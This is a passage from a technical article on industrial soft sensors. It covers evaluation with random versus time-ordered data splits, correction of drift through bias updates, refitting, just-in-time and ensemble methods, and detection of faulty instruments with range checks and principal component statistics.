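An engineer who tested on only one period might have approved the model if it was the last, but would have rejected it if it was the third. Each period contains 17 to 78 measurements, so chance explains part of the spread in the results.

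The flow estimates had both their smallest RMSE and their worst R-squared in the third period, because the flow barely varied then. The standard deviation of the flow, calculated from RMSE and R-squared, was about 24 m³/h in the first period and only about 4 m³/h in the third.

The same effect complicates the comparison of splits. For the flow, the random forest's R-squared fell from 0.88 with a random split to 0.04 with a time-ordered one, but its RMSE improved slightly, from 8.5 to 8.2. The flow varied less in the later test period, so R-squared alone exaggerates the damage. For conductivity, the estimates did get worse, with the RMSE rising from 63 to 86. The study lacks a comparison with persistence, which would have shown how useful either estimate was.

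*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) supports repeating the test. On 62 real series from different fields, testing a model on several randomly chosen later periods generally gave the most accurate estimate of its future error. Cross-validation was competitive when a series had stable statistical properties, but that is risky to assume for a plant whose feed and catalyst change.

### Two units at one refinery

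The clearest comparison of splits for soft sensors uses data from the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava. In *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry*, Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues (2021) designed linear sensors for two units and tested them with both kinds of split. They did not test neural networks, but they used real laboratory results, which most of the neural comparisons lack.

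The first unit treats heavy gas oil with hydrogen. The quality variable is the temperature at which 95% of the product has evaporated, and the laboratory measured it 689 times in almost two years. The refinery already had a sensor whose only input was a pressure-corrected temperature. Operators trusted it, but its estimates had begun to differ from the laboratory's measurements after changes in the feed. For the new sensors, the researchers and the plant's staff chose 30 candidate inputs.

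The second unit is a distillation column behind a catalytic cracker. The laboratory had measured the main impurity in the column's bottom product 181 times over more than two years. The existing sensor used three of the 11 candidate inputs.

The researchers fitted all the sensors, including the existing ones, to half of the data and tested them on the other half. In the time-ordered test, they trained on the first half. For the random test, they averaged the results of 50 random divisions. The table gives the RMSE, with each quality variable scaled to run from 0 to 1. PCA regression finds the weighted sums of the inputs that vary most, without using the quality variable, and runs a regression on those sums. Subset selection searches for a small group of inputs that works well.

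| Sensor | Gas oil, random | Gas oil, time-ordered | Cracker, random | Cracker, time-ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing sensor | 0.105 | 0.114 | 0.121 | 0.117 |
| Linear regression, no penalty | 0.086 | 0.184 | 0.105 | 0.120 |
| PCA regression | 0.087 | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.096 |
| PLS | 0.085 | 0.158 | 0.106 | 0.104 |
| Lasso | 0.086 | 0.145 | 0.106 | 0.099 |
| Subset selection | 0.086 | 0.190 | 0.106 | 0.099 |
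| Subset selection with cross-validation | 0.087 | 0.182 | 0.110 | 0.099 |

In the random test on the gas-oil unit, all six new sensors had errors 17 to 19% lower than the existing sensor's. But in the time-ordered test, five of the six had errors 27 to 67% higher. Only PCA regression still beat the existing sensor, by about 10%. Since it was the best of six on the same test data, its real advantage is probably smaller.

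On the cracking unit, only the unpenalised regression did better in the random test than on later data. The other five new sensors had slightly lower errors on later data, and they were more accurate than the existing sensor in both tests.

Mojto and colleagues attribute the difference to operating conditions. The cracking unit changed its conditions several times in both halves of the record, so the first half covered most of the conditions in the second. The gas-oil unit varied more in the second half than in the first. Its new sensors also used 12 to 24 inputs, where the existing one used a single temperature. With more inputs, there are more weights that may fit the training period only by coincidence, and such a weight causes errors only when its input moves to a new range.

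The sampling rate may also have contributed. The gas-oil laboratory produced about one result a day, and the cracker's about one every four days, so a random split left the gas-oil training data with rows closer in time to each test row.

Even the time-ordered results are probably too favourable. The researchers removed outliers before dividing the data, so the later half influenced which rows counted as outliers. On the gas-oil unit, this step discarded a third of the plant measurements left after shutdowns were removed. Some were surely faulty readings, but others may have come from unusual operation, when a soft sensor in service would still have to give an estimate. The cracker's test set also seems to have contained only about 74 results. Each RMSE is therefore uncertain by roughly 8%, and the differences among the new sensors mean little.

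### What random splits can show

Mojto and colleagues included the random test to see what each method could achieve if engineers adapted the sensor to changing conditions. A time-ordered test cannot show this, because a poor result could mean either that the sensor lacks the right inputs or that its training data did not cover the test conditions.

Using both tests can separate these faults, as in the gas-oil record. In the time-ordered test, the new sensors missed two long stretches of laboratory results. With random splits, they followed one stretch much better, so the inputs contained the necessary information but the earlier training data did not cover those conditions. They still missed the other stretch, and Mojto and colleagues conclude that the plant needs to look for additional inputs there.

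This diagnosis works for a linear sensor with a couple of dozen weights, but a network with thousands could fit both stretches of data just by reproducing neighbouring results.

Some researchers still use random splits, but for a limited purpose. Es Sellami and colleagues call the random split an interpolation benchmark, a test of how well a model estimates between conditions in its training data. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) reports the random-split result as an upper bound on what the data allow. The bound is not strict, since five of the new sensors on the cracking unit did better on later data than with random splits.

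Using the score from a random split to choose between models is harder to defend. The same 2026 study trained 112 versions of a classifier for sensor data. Their median precision was 0.99 with a random split, but 0.80 on devices and 0.53 on people not in the training data. Among the 83 versions that scored above 0.95 with the random split, those that scored higher on it tended to score lower on new devices and new people. At Slovnaft, PLS had the lowest error on the gas-oil unit with a random split, but its error on later data was 39% higher than the existing sensor's.

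An evaluation method can be designed for time series and still not test on later data. Kojima and Kaneko (2019), in *New Evaluation Method of Soft Sensors Considering Characteristics of Time Series Data*, proposed training on all the available rows and choosing the settings by how well the model estimates points halfway between them. In a simulated chemical plant with only ten training samples, this led to an average R-squared of 0.51 on 980 test samples, against 0.43 for ordinary cross-validation, and took 17 seconds instead of 44. Kojima and Kaneko report that the method also found suitable settings faster on the debutanizer, but they give no accuracy figures. Because each midpoint lies between two rows that the model has already learned from, the check favors settings that interpolate well, just as a random split does. The method can help to choose settings when data are very scarce, but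 measuring the finished sensor's accuracy still requires a test on later data.

The evidence that random splits mislead is also mixed. *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring*, a 2026 review, cites a comparison of six ways of selecting models in which the dependence between neighbouring observations caused no systematic error. Cross-validation with whole blocks of time gave steadier estimates in that comparison than a test on the final segment alone. According to the review, however, removing a block can take away the only examples of some conditions, which forces the model to extrapolate.

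### Neural networks on later data

Few recent results for neural soft sensors come from tests on later data, and they do not favour large networks. The debutanizer study, in which PLS had a lower RMSE than the networks, also varied the boundary between the fitting and tuning data. The table gives the average R-squared on the later test samples and its standard deviation across these boundaries.

| Model | R-squared on later data |
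|---|---|
| PLS, inputs selected by causal strength | 0.74 ± 0.03 |
| PLS, all inputs | 0.60 ± 0.01 |
| LSTM | 0.42 ± 0.10 |
| Transformer | 0.30 ± 0.12 |
| Gated recurrent unit (a simpler relative of the LSTM) | 0.28 ± 0.13 |

The choice of boundary affected the networks' scores much more than the PLS scores. None of the models received past butane values, so the comparison tests what they learned from the plant measurements. This is a demanding test, because a plant that still takes samples could also give the model its latest laboratory results.

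The study also shows that tuning on earlier data does not prevent every mistake. As the researchers gradually added more recent readings to the inputs, the error on the tuning data kept falling. The error on the later test data fell until there were three extra readings per measurement, then rose, because the model began to fit peculiarities of the tuning period. Tuning over several periods would make this less likely.

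*Knowledge-Based Feature Selection Substantially Enhances Data-Driven Wastewater Treatment Modeling*, from July 2026, tested three LSTM-type networks that estimate a treatment plant's emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. The researchers then applied the networks, without retraining, to a summer period in which much more water entered the plant. All three became less accurate. One gave estimates that were consistently too high but still followed the rises and falls, while the two networks with attention failed to reproduce the peaks. A constant or proportional error is fairly easy to correct using new laboratory results, but missed peaks are not, and a single RMSE would not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

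### Rare upsets and separate scores

A time-ordered test covers only the conditions that occurred during the test period. If serious upsets occur at random times, twice a year on average, a three-month test has a 61% chance (*e*⁻⁰·⁵) of containing none. Such a test can't measure how well the soft sensor performs during serious upsets, however many laboratory results it includes.

An upset in the test period may also leave little trace in the score. Suppose the butane sensor has an RMSE of 0.10 percentage points over 269 ordinary results and is wrong by 0.50 points on one result during an upset. The RMSE over all 270 is

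$$\sqrt{\frac{269\times0.10^2+0.50^2}{270}}=0.104$$

The error that matters most to the operator has raised the RMSE by only 4%.

Engineers can reveal such weaknesses by scoring each operating regime separately. For the column, one regime could be steady operation and another the 24 hours after any large change in the feed. If the RMSE is 0.08 for 240 results from steady operation and 0.30 for 30 results from after feed changes, the overall RMSE is 0.125. This is below the margin of 0.2 points, even though the sensor is unreliable after feed changes, when the operator needs it most. Engineers also need a separate persistence baseline for each regime, since repeating the last result works well in steady operation but badly after a change.

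Engineers should define regimes from plant measurements, such as the feed flow, before they look at the errors. Otherwise they can choose boundaries that make the sensor look more accurate than it is. The RMSE is also uncertain when a regime has few results. With 30 results, the uncertainty is about 13%. If a regime has only two or three results, it is better to list the individual errors.

Another limitation is that the installed model differs slightly from the tested one. After the third test in the schedule, engineers would normally refit the network to all 1,371 results to avoid wasting the newest data. Strictly speaking, the tests measure how well the building procedure works, and nobody has yet tested the final network.

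### Silent live trials

Engineers test that final network in a silent live trial. The soft sensor runs on the plant's live readings and stores each estimate with its time, but doesn't send it to the operators or the controllers. As laboratory results arrive, engineers compare them with the stored estimates. For the column, the trial from October to December would provide 275 comparisons.

The trial removes several doubts that a test on archived data leaves. The network cannot be tuned to the laboratory results, because they do not exist yet. The program must handle missing signals and faulty instruments as they occur, and any late input it depends on will delay the estimate. The plant can also ask the laboratory for extra samples after a feed change, which adds results from the regime where they are scarcest. To keep the comparison fair, engineers should write down the required accuracy for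 each regime before the trial starts, and restart the trial if they change the network.

Little evidence from such trials has been published. Es Sellami and colleagues call for longer assessments on new data before their models are deployed, but their own tests used past records, as did those at Slovnaft and on the debutanizer. The main drawback of a silent trial is delay, since the operator gets no benefit for three months, and the trial may still miss a rare upset.

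A silent trial also does not change how the plant is run, so it may not reveal that the network has learned the wrong sign for the effect of reflux. That fault would appear only once someone acts on the estimates.

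## Drift after commissioning and correction from new laboratory results

After the silent trial ends and operators start to see the estimates, the network's weights stay fixed but the plant keeps changing. This drift makes the estimates less accurate. Engineers correct for it with new laboratory results, by shifting the estimates or refitting the model.

### Where drift comes from

According to Lim and colleagues, soft sensors often fail after commissioning because the feed changes, someone alters the equipment, or deposits build up on it (fouling). Catalysts also lose activity and machinery wears. Deposits or cold weather can plug a pressure tap, the small opening that connects a gauge to the process, and make the gauge read wrongly. Many of these changes are slow, but a new catalyst, a cleaned heat exchanger or a recalibrated thermometer can shift the soft sensor's error within a day.

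Lim and colleagues add that when someone recalibrates laboratory equipment that has drifted, the soft sensor's apparent error suddenly drops. The soft sensor may already have been accurate before the recalibration.

The remedy for drift depends on whether the inputs have changed or their relation to the quality variable has. Suppose the hypothetical column begins to run with its tray at 88 °C, colder than anything in the training data, and the butane content still rises by 0.1 percentage points for each degree of cooling. The product then contains 2.5% butane, but the two-unit network estimates only 2.36% because its sigmoids level off. The relation between temperature and butane content hasn't changed, so training data from colder conditions would solve the problem.

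In the other case, a new feed contains a component that changes the boiling temperature, so a tray temperature of 95 °C now corresponds to 2.1% butane instead of 1.8%. Every input looks normal, and only a laboratory result can reveal the change.

A faulty instrument also changes the relation, because the same reading now corresponds to a different product. If the thermometer reads 1 °C too low, the linear formula's estimates are all 0.1 points too high. The network's estimates are about 0.08 points too high near 96 °C and 0.12 points too high near 92 °C, because its curve is steeper at lower temperatures. The Funatsu Laboratory, a research group that develops soft sensors, distinguishes three patterns of degradation in its teaching slides: a shift in the quality values, a shift in the input values and a change in slope.

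Changes that barely show in the inputs are the hardest to handle. In *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied a mineral thickener, a tank in which solids settle out of slurry. They trained seven kinds of model, five of them neural networks, on normal operation only. When the feed load changed visibly, the models' errors differed widely. When the change was hidden, as when dosing failed for the chemical that makes particles clump, all seven did about equally badly. Their mean absolute errors were between 0.0228 and 0.0244, at least 60 times as large as in normal operation. The models were almost perfect in normal operation, which suggests simulated data. The contrast would probably be smaller at a real plant, but a better network still could not make up for information missing from its inputs.

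### The bias update

The simplest correction subtracts a constant, the bias, from every estimate. Each new laboratory result changes the bias a little:

$$r_i=\hat{y}(s_i)-y_i, \qquad b_i=(1-k)\,b_{i-1}+k\,r_i, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{corrected}}(t)=\hat{y}(t)-b_i$$

The residual *r*ᵢ is the raw estimate at the sample time *s*ᵢ minus the laboratory result *y*ᵢ. The constant *k*, between 0 and 1, sets how far each result moves the bias. Lim and colleagues explain that plants usually smooth the bias this way so that a new result does not abruptly disturb the controller.

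The residual has to use the raw estimate. If an engineer puts the corrected estimate into the same formula, the bias correction settles at half the true error.

Suppose the raw estimate is suddenly wrong by a constant amount *D*. Every residual then equals *D*, and the error that remains after result *i* is

$$e_i=D-b_i=D-(1-k)\,b_{i-1}-kD=(1-k)\,e_{i-1}$$

Each result therefore leaves a fraction 1 − *k* of the previous error. If the butane sensor starts to read 0.30 points low and *k* is 0.3, the correction proceeds as follows:

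| Laboratory results since the shift | Hours since the shift | Bias | Remaining error | Estimate when the product contains 2.10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 points | 1.80% |
| 1 | 2 to 10 | −0.09 | 0.21 points | 1.89% |
| 2 | 10 to 18 | −0.15 | 0.15 points | 1.95% |
| 3 | 18 to 26 | −0.20 | 0.10 points | 2.00% |

The shorter times apply if the shift comes just before a sample, and the longer ones if it comes just after. Even in the best case, the estimate for this off-specification product takes 18 hours to reach the 2.0% limit.

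The bias update works much better for slow drift. If fouling adds 0.01 points of error a day, the corrected estimate is never wrong by much more than 0.01 points.

A larger *k* would remove a sudden error faster, but it would also pass on more of the laboratory's random error. If single results have a standard deviation of *σ*ₗₐᵦ and their errors are independent, the bias has a standard deviation of

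$$\sigma_b=\sigma_{\text{lab}}\sqrt{\frac{k}{2-k}}$$

For a laboratory error of 0.05 points, this is 0.05 points with *k* = 1 and 0.02 points with *k* = 0.3.

One badly wrong result does more harm. Suppose the sensor is accurate, the product contains 2.1% butane, and the laboratory reports 1.6% because someone mixed up two bottles. The residual is +0.50, the bias becomes 0.15, and the corrected estimate falls to 1.95%. The next correct result, eight hours later, raises the estimate to just under 2.00%, so off-specification product looks acceptable for 16 hours.

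One residual is not enough to distinguish a sampling mistake from a real shift in the process. The operator may know that the feed has changed or that a worker did not flush the sample line, so plants ask operators to accept or reject each result before it can change the bias. However, an operator who rejects a result because it differs from the soft sensor's estimate may stop the bias from correcting a real error. A repeat sample is a better way to check such a result.

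The residual must also compare the laboratory result with the estimate for the time the sample was taken. In the earlier example of the cooling tray, the 14:00 sample contained 2.05% butane, and by the time the result arrived at 16:00 the product contained 2.35%. An accurate soft sensor would have estimated both values correctly. If the control system subtracted the laboratory result from the 16:00 estimate, it would calculate a false residual of 0.30 percentage points and lower the estimate by 0.09 points just as the butane was rising.

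A constant bias cannot correct a change in slope, either. Suppose the linear formula is still right at 95 °C, but the butane content now rises by 0.15 percentage points per degree of cooling instead of 0.10. At 93 °C the formula gives 2.0% but the product contains 2.1%, and the bias gradually makes up the difference. When the tray returns to 95 °C, the corrected estimate is 0.1 points too high.

Recalibrating the laboratory's equipment can have a similar effect. If the results had drifted to 0.20 points too low, the bias would have lowered the estimates too. After the recalibration, the estimates would stay too low until several new results had restored the bias.

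Despite these limits, Lawrence and colleagues report that plants use bias updates more often than retraining. Mojto and colleagues counted corrections at 23 to 28% in their random-split tests on the cracking unit, and thought a bias update would be enough in practice when conditions there changed.

### Refitting on recent results

Retraining can change the slopes as well as the constant. A moving-window model refits its weights at intervals to the most recent results only. For the column, a 90-day window would hold 270 results.

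A moving window drops older laboratory results, including those from operating conditions that may return. If the plant runs on a different feed from December to February, the window contains no results from that period by June, and the model has to extrapolate when the feed returns. A shorter window drops results sooner and makes the model follow random errors more closely, while a longer one keeps results from before the process changed.

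Refitting can also make the model less accurate if an instrument was faulty when the data were collected. If a thermometer sticks at 95 °C for a month, 90 of the 270 rows pair that reading with varying butane contents. The refitted model gives the thermometer less weight, so its estimates respond too weakly to temperature after the repair.

Recursive models reduce the weight of every old result by a factor *λ* whenever a new one arrives, which avoids a sharp cut-off. *Soft Sensor Model Maintenance* (Chen, Castillo and colleagues, 2015) compared a recursive model with selective updating on 29 months of records from three distillation columns. The laboratory measured the quality variable about every six hours. A PLS model with four inputs was trained on the first 735 results and estimated the next 750.

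| Updating | RMSE | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.61 |
| Selective (10 updates) | 0.644 | 0.71 |
| Recursive (after every result) | 0.630 | 0.72 |

The recursive model had the lowest error, but its weights swung widely and some repeatedly changed sign. The factor *λ* was 0.9, so the latest seven results, less than two days of data, carried half of the total weight in the fit. A model weight that changes sign for no physical reason is hard to explain to an operator and dangerous in a controller.

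In selective updating, a Kalman filter tracks the weights that fit the new results, revising its estimate a little after each one. If these weights stay far from those in use for several results in a row, the program refits the model to 20 new results and 20 spread evenly over the old training data. It does not refit while separate checks on the inputs indicate a process fault. During one such period of about 20 results, the weights seemed to need an update, but the program left the model unchanged because the process was abnormal. The weights never changed sign.

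Chen and colleagues chose the values of *λ* and the number of new results that performed best, which probably makes both methods look a little better than they are. They did not test a plain bias update. The model without updates had a large offset over the first 320 results, and a bias update might have removed much of it.

*Slack More, Predict Better* describes the same choice for neural soft sensors. A plant with slow drift can retrain the sensor every day or week, or only after an error measure has exceeded a threshold several times in a row. For the column, each daily retraining would add only three laboratory results. Waiting for three large errors in a row gives more protection against a single wrong result, but the third appears at least 18 hours after a sudden shift.

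Lu and Chiang (2018), in *Semi-supervised online soft sensor maintenance experiences in the chemical industry*, object that rebuilding a model on recent data is not robust when the data include outliers, downtime and transients. Their method keeps the relation inside a PLS model and updates only the means and variances that scale its inputs and output. With one input, the model has the form

$$\hat{y}=\bar{y}+c\,\frac{s_y}{s_T}\,(T-\bar{T})$$

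where *T̄* and *ȳ* are the means, *s*ₜ and *s*ᵧ the standard deviations, and *c* stays fixed. If a faulty thermometer lowers the average reading from 95 to 94 °C while the average butane content stays at 1.8%, moving *T̄* to 94 °C corrects every estimate. The method uses statistics that resist outliers. It updates only when one indicator detects inputs outside the model's range or another detects a lasting rise in the filtered error. Lu and Chiang report that it improved the estimates in simulated online use on industrial data, and that it alerted engineers when the original model was poor enough to need rebuilding.

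### Just-in-time models

A just-in-time model stores past results instead of a fixed set of weights. For each new estimate, it finds past samples with similar plant measurements and fits a small model to them. It can therefore use results from last winter when the winter feed returns. A recursive model gives the most weight to the newest samples, so it fails after an abrupt change such as a catalyst replacement, when those samples all come from before the change.

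Kim (2014), in *Statistical Modeling Method for Efficiency Improvement of Industrial Processes*, describes just-in-time soft sensors at the Oita plant of the Japanese company Showa Denko, work that Kim and colleagues had also published in a journal in 2013. Each past sample *n* receives the weight

$$\omega_n=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_n}{\varphi\,\sigma_d}\right)$$

where *d*ₙ is its distance from the current measurements and *σ*_d is the standard deviation of the distances. With *φ* = 0.5, the value in use, an identical sample has a weight of 1, and samples one and two standard deviations away have weights of 0.14 and 0.02. A PLS model fitted with these weights makes the estimate.

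One of the sensors estimates the aromatics in cracked gasoline, which the laboratory measures once a day. It replaced an ordinary PLS model that was corrected by a bias update. Its database holds the 30 newest samples and 395 permanent ones from a full year of operation, which keep rare conditions represented. The RMSE fell by 30%, and operating costs fell by about 0.6% because the plant could run its furnace slightly cooler. The control system had run stably for more than two years when Kim wrote.

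The error figures cover much less time. They compare about 60 daily results from May and June 2011, under the old model, with about 60 from October and November 2011, under the new one. A difference of 30% is too large to be chance alone, but the seasons and operating conditions may have contributed. A second just-in-time sensor, for an impurity in an acetyl plant, had been in use for more than a year and a half. The impurity became 32.5% less variable, but the plant had introduced its first soft sensor and a new controller together, so the improvement cannot be credited to the just-in-time method.

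Chen and colleagues note that just-in-time models cannot represent new process behaviour if the database has no examples of it. These models also calculate similarity from the plant measurements. If a new feed changes the butane content at 95 °C, old samples at 95 °C still match perfectly, but their butane values are now wrong. The newest samples help, but if all 425 samples in the gasoline database were equally similar, the newest 30 would carry only 7% of the weight. Kim writes that there has been little research on which samples to keep. A changing process needs recent samples, a strongly curved relation needs many samples close together, and some processes need both.

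### Ensembles and transfer learning

An ensemble combines the estimates of several models. Chemical Processing's *Consider Robust Inferential Sensors* (2014), written by current and former Dow specialists, describes one that estimates propylene in a distillation column. It averages three short equations that use different inputs, so the plant still has an estimate when one instrument fails. Averaging does not help if all the models were built on data from the same period and the process then changes, because their errors are likely to move in the same direction. Engineers can give more weight to the models that have been most accurate recently, but the ensemble can then become less accurate in rare conditions or adapt to faults, as a moving-window model can.

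Transfer learning can adapt a model to a similar unit, or to the same unit after a change. *From Drift to Adaptation to the failed ML model* (Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an industrial model that had failed. Even refitting only the 51 numbers in the output layer of the column's 10,101-weight network would take 17 days if engineers waited for one new laboratory result per number. Refitting only that layer fails if the changed process depends on a pattern that the old hidden layer ignores.

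### Correcting a network without retraining it

Zong and colleagues point out that if a plant validated its soft sensor before use, retraining also invalidates that approval because it changes the weights. Their 2026 method leaves the network unchanged and adds a correction with 839 adjustable parameters. At the start of each operating period, a large language model uses the shift logs and maintenance records to classify the likely problem as an offset, a scale error, a different load, a faster or slower response, or a changed relation between the network's internal state and the quality variable. The method then adjusts the size of the correction using delayed true values and the plant measurements, with built-in limits that shrink it when the evidence is weak.

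The method reduced the error under hidden changes by about 20% for all seven models. It also reduced the error during process faults by 7 to 25% on a public simulation of penicillin fermentation. Zong and colleagues also tested the method's parts separately for one recurrent network on the thickener. The table gives the mean absolute error in thousandths.

| Version | Hidden changes | Visible changes |
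|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 22.96 | 0.67 |
| With delayed true values | 20.46 | 0.66 |
| With plant measurements as well | 18.47 | 0.56 |
| With the language model as well (full method) | 18.33 | 0.55 |
| Full method without the limits | 5.31 | 0.73 |

Under hidden changes, the language model accounted for only 3% of the improvement, while more than half came from the delayed true values, which a bias update also uses. Removing the limits cut the error under hidden changes to less than a third of its previous value, but made the estimates under visible changes worse than those of the network alone. In this test, the limits prevented far more useful correction than harmful correction. A plant still has reason to want some limit, because it does not know in advance which kind of change will occur.

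### The case for a durable model

Every method of correction needs someone to maintain it. Kano and Fujiwara (2013), in *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries*, concluded that maintenance-free soft sensors would need further research. *Comprehensive Analysis on Machine Learning Approaches for Interpretable and Stable Soft Sensors*, a 2025 review, still lists stability as a challenge, although accuracy has improved.

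Lim and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model partly by its durability, the time it can run before it needs retuning or retraining. They argue that plant staff would typically prefer a slightly less accurate model that lasts longer, because the production lost while a soft sensor is unreliable or out of service can cost far more than a small loss of accuracy. Suppose one butane model starts with an RMSE of 0.08 points and gets worse by 0.02 points a month, while another starts at 0.10 and gets worse by 0.005. The first would do better in a test on the first month of new data, but the second is more accurate after six weeks. After six months, the first model's error is 0.20 points and the second's is 0.13.

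The longest published record supports simple models. In 2004 Dow installed soft sensors that estimated the nitrogen oxides from two gas turbines, using short equations found by a search program. According to Chemical Processing, the sensors passed their accuracy audits for ten years. A sensor with a relative error below 7.5% needed an audit only once a year, the longest interval the law allowed, and Dow's sensors kept to that schedule except for one six-month interval. The equations kept their form even after Dow rebuilt both turbines in 2008, although this type of sensor usually needs its constants refitted once a quarter or when the estimates deteriorate. According to the same article, at least 30% of soft sensors in use have to work 20% outside the range of their training data, where they need a complete redesign. The article promotes its authors' own technology and reports no neural network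 run alongside for comparison.

At the Slovnaft cracking unit, the new sensors were more accurate than the existing three-input sensor over the whole test period, but when conditions changed near the end, all of them drifted away from the laboratory results while the existing sensor stayed accurate. Choosing inputs by their direct influence may reduce this trade-off, but *Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling* reports steadier results across different divisions of the training data, not over years of service.

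These results concern linear models and short equations. The longest period of service described so far for a neural soft sensor is the year at the Italian coker, so there is little evidence on how neural soft sensors perform as they age. Retraining also gives a network thousands of new weights, so engineers have to check again that its estimates respond to reflux and other inputs in the right direction.

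### What a plant loses by sampling less

A soft sensor that works well tempts the plant to take fewer samples, as the coker's operators did. Chemical Processing counts this among the benefits, because workers spend less time in dangerous places. But every correction depends on laboratory results. If the column went from three samples a day to one, at 06:00, the effects would be as follows:

| | Three samples a day | One sample a day |
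|---|---|---|
| Longest wait for a result that can reveal a sudden shift | 10 hours | 26 hours |
| Product made in that time | 800 tonnes | 2,080 tonnes |
| Third result after a shift | 18 to 26 hours | 50 to 74 hours |
| Time to collect 20 new results for a refit | 7 days | 20 days |
| Results from October to December | 275 | 92 |

A wrong laboratory result would also distort the estimate for a day, until the next result could begin to correct it. With a third as many results, the plant would know the soft sensor's RMSE less precisely, and a feed change that lasted half a day might not be sampled at all. The soft sensor's own estimates cannot replace the missing results, because they contain no independent information about its error.

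A plant can therefore cut laboratory sampling most in steady operation, when an extra sample usually confirms what the operator already knows. It can keep a regular minimum and add samples after feed changes, cleaning, catalyst replacement and instrument repairs, when the relation between the inputs and the quality variable is most likely to have changed.

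## Recognising estimates that should not be trusted

A soft sensor gives an estimate for any set of readings, and that estimate can be wrong for three reasons. A faulty instrument, such as a broken thermometer, may give the network a wrong value. The readings may be correct but come from an operating condition unlike the training data. Or the process may have changed while the readings still look normal, as with the new feed in the earlier example.

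Software can often detect a faulty instrument or an unfamiliar condition from the plant measurements alone, but detecting a changed process takes a new laboratory result. Until that result arrives, the only clues come from sources other than the instruments, such as the shift logs and maintenance records that Zong and colleagues gave to a language model.

### Checking each reading

The simplest checks look at one instrument at a time. A reading *x*ⱼ passes the range test and the frozen-value test if

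$$L_j \le x_j(t) \le U_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{0\le i<m} x_j(t-i)-\min_{0\le i<m} x_j(t-i) > \varepsilon_j$$

The limits *L*ⱼ and *U*ⱼ can be the ends of the instrument's scale, where a broken wire often sends the signal, or the lowest and highest values in the training data. The second test checks that the last *m* readings have varied by more than a small amount *ε*ⱼ. If a working thermometer's readings always vary by a few hundredths of a degree, one that gives 30 identical readings in a row is probably stuck. This test would take no more than half an hour to catch the thermometer that stuck at 95 °C for a month.

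Engineers can set *m* a little above the longest flat stretch in good data, because an instrument with coarse resolution may repeat the same reading for a while. They should run the test on the live signal, since compression adds flat stretches to archived data.

Tight range limits cause many false alarms when a soft sensor has many inputs. If the limits for each of 20 inputs contain 99% of normal values, and the inputs vary independently, at least one input is outside its limits 18% of the time.

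### Normal readings in an abnormal combination

A principal component model checks the readings together. Engineers rescale each measurement to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. They then find the weighted sums that vary most, called principal components, and keep the first *r*. *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022) gives the two usual statistics, which in expanded form are

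$$T^2=\sum_{k=1}^{r}\frac{t_k^2}{\lambda_k}, \qquad \text{SPE}=\sum_{j=1}^{p}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2$$

Here *t*ₖ is the value of component *k*, *λ*ₖ is its variance in the training data, and *x̂*ⱼ is the value of measurement *j* reconstructed from the *r* components. Hotelling's T-squared measures how far the plant is from its average condition along the directions in which it normally varies. The squared reconstruction error, or SPE, measures how far the readings depart from their usual relations to each other.

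In the hypothetical column, two neighbouring trays both average 95 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and their temperatures have a correlation of 0.98. The model keeps one component, which is proportional to the sum of the two rescaled temperatures. Its variance is 1.98, and the variance left over is 0.02. If the temperatures follow a bell curve, T-squared stays below 6.7 and the SPE below 0.13 in 99% of normal readings.

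| Situation | First tray | Second tray | T-squared (limit 6.7) | SPE (limit 0.13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First thermometer reads 4 °C too high | 97 °C | 93 °C | 0 | 2.0 |
| Column runs colder than in the training data | 88 °C | 88 °C | 12.4 | 0 |
| New feed raises butane from 1.8 to 2.1% | 95 °C | 95 °C | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, each temperature is only one standard deviation from its average, so both pass the range test. But the two trays differ by 4 °C, ten times the usual gap of about 0.4 °C, and the SPE is 15 times its limit. In the second row, the thermometers agree, and T-squared shows that the column is in a new operating region. Neither statistic responds to the new feed.

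A large SPE can also come from a genuine event that changes how the temperatures relate, and *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) treats it mainly as a sign of such novel events. T-squared can also miss an unfamiliar condition. If a polymer reactor makes one grade at 70 °C and another at 90 °C for equal times, the average is 80 °C. T-squared is zero there, although the plant may never have run at that temperature. Measuring the distance to the nearest training rows would reveal the gap.

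The usual limit for T-squared comes from the F-distribution. *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) explains that this limit assumes the measurements follow a multivariate normal distribution. Plant data often don't, so engineers can instead set the limit at a percentile of the T-squared values seen in normal operation. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) uses 99th-percentile limits on a simulated reactor and distillation column, and confirms a fault only after three consecutive samples exceed the limit. At one check a minute, a single 99% limit would give about 14 false alarms a day. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would happen only about once in two years, but successive readings resemble each other, so the real improvement is smaller.

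### Reconstructing a faulty input

Once the SPE has exceeded its limit, the same model can help to find the faulty instrument and replace its reading. *ABIGX* (2023) describes the procedure, called fault reconstruction. The program takes each instrument in turn and finds the correction *f* that makes the SPE as small as possible while leaving the other readings alone:

$$f_i=\arg\min_{f}\ \text{SPE}(x-f\,e_i)$$

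The vector *e*ᵢ has a 1 in the entry for instrument *i* and 0 in the others. The instrument whose correction lowers the SPE most is probably the faulty one.

Two thermometers are not enough to identify the faulty reading, because lowering the first from 97 to 93 °C brings the SPE to zero, and so does raising the second from 93 to 97 °C. If a third tray with the same average and correlations is added, and its thermometer also reads 93 °C, the SPE is 2.67. Lowering the first reading to 93 °C still brings it to zero, but the best change to either of the others, to 95 °C, only reduces it to 2.0. The program therefore replaces the first reading with 93 °C. With the linear formula, this raises the butane estimate from 1.6% to 2.0%, which is the limit.

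A simpler method selects the sensor with the largest share of the SPE as the faulty one. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) points out that this can pick the wrong sensor even when only one is faulty. With reconstruction, no working sensor can score higher than the faulty one, but it can tie, as with the two thermometers.

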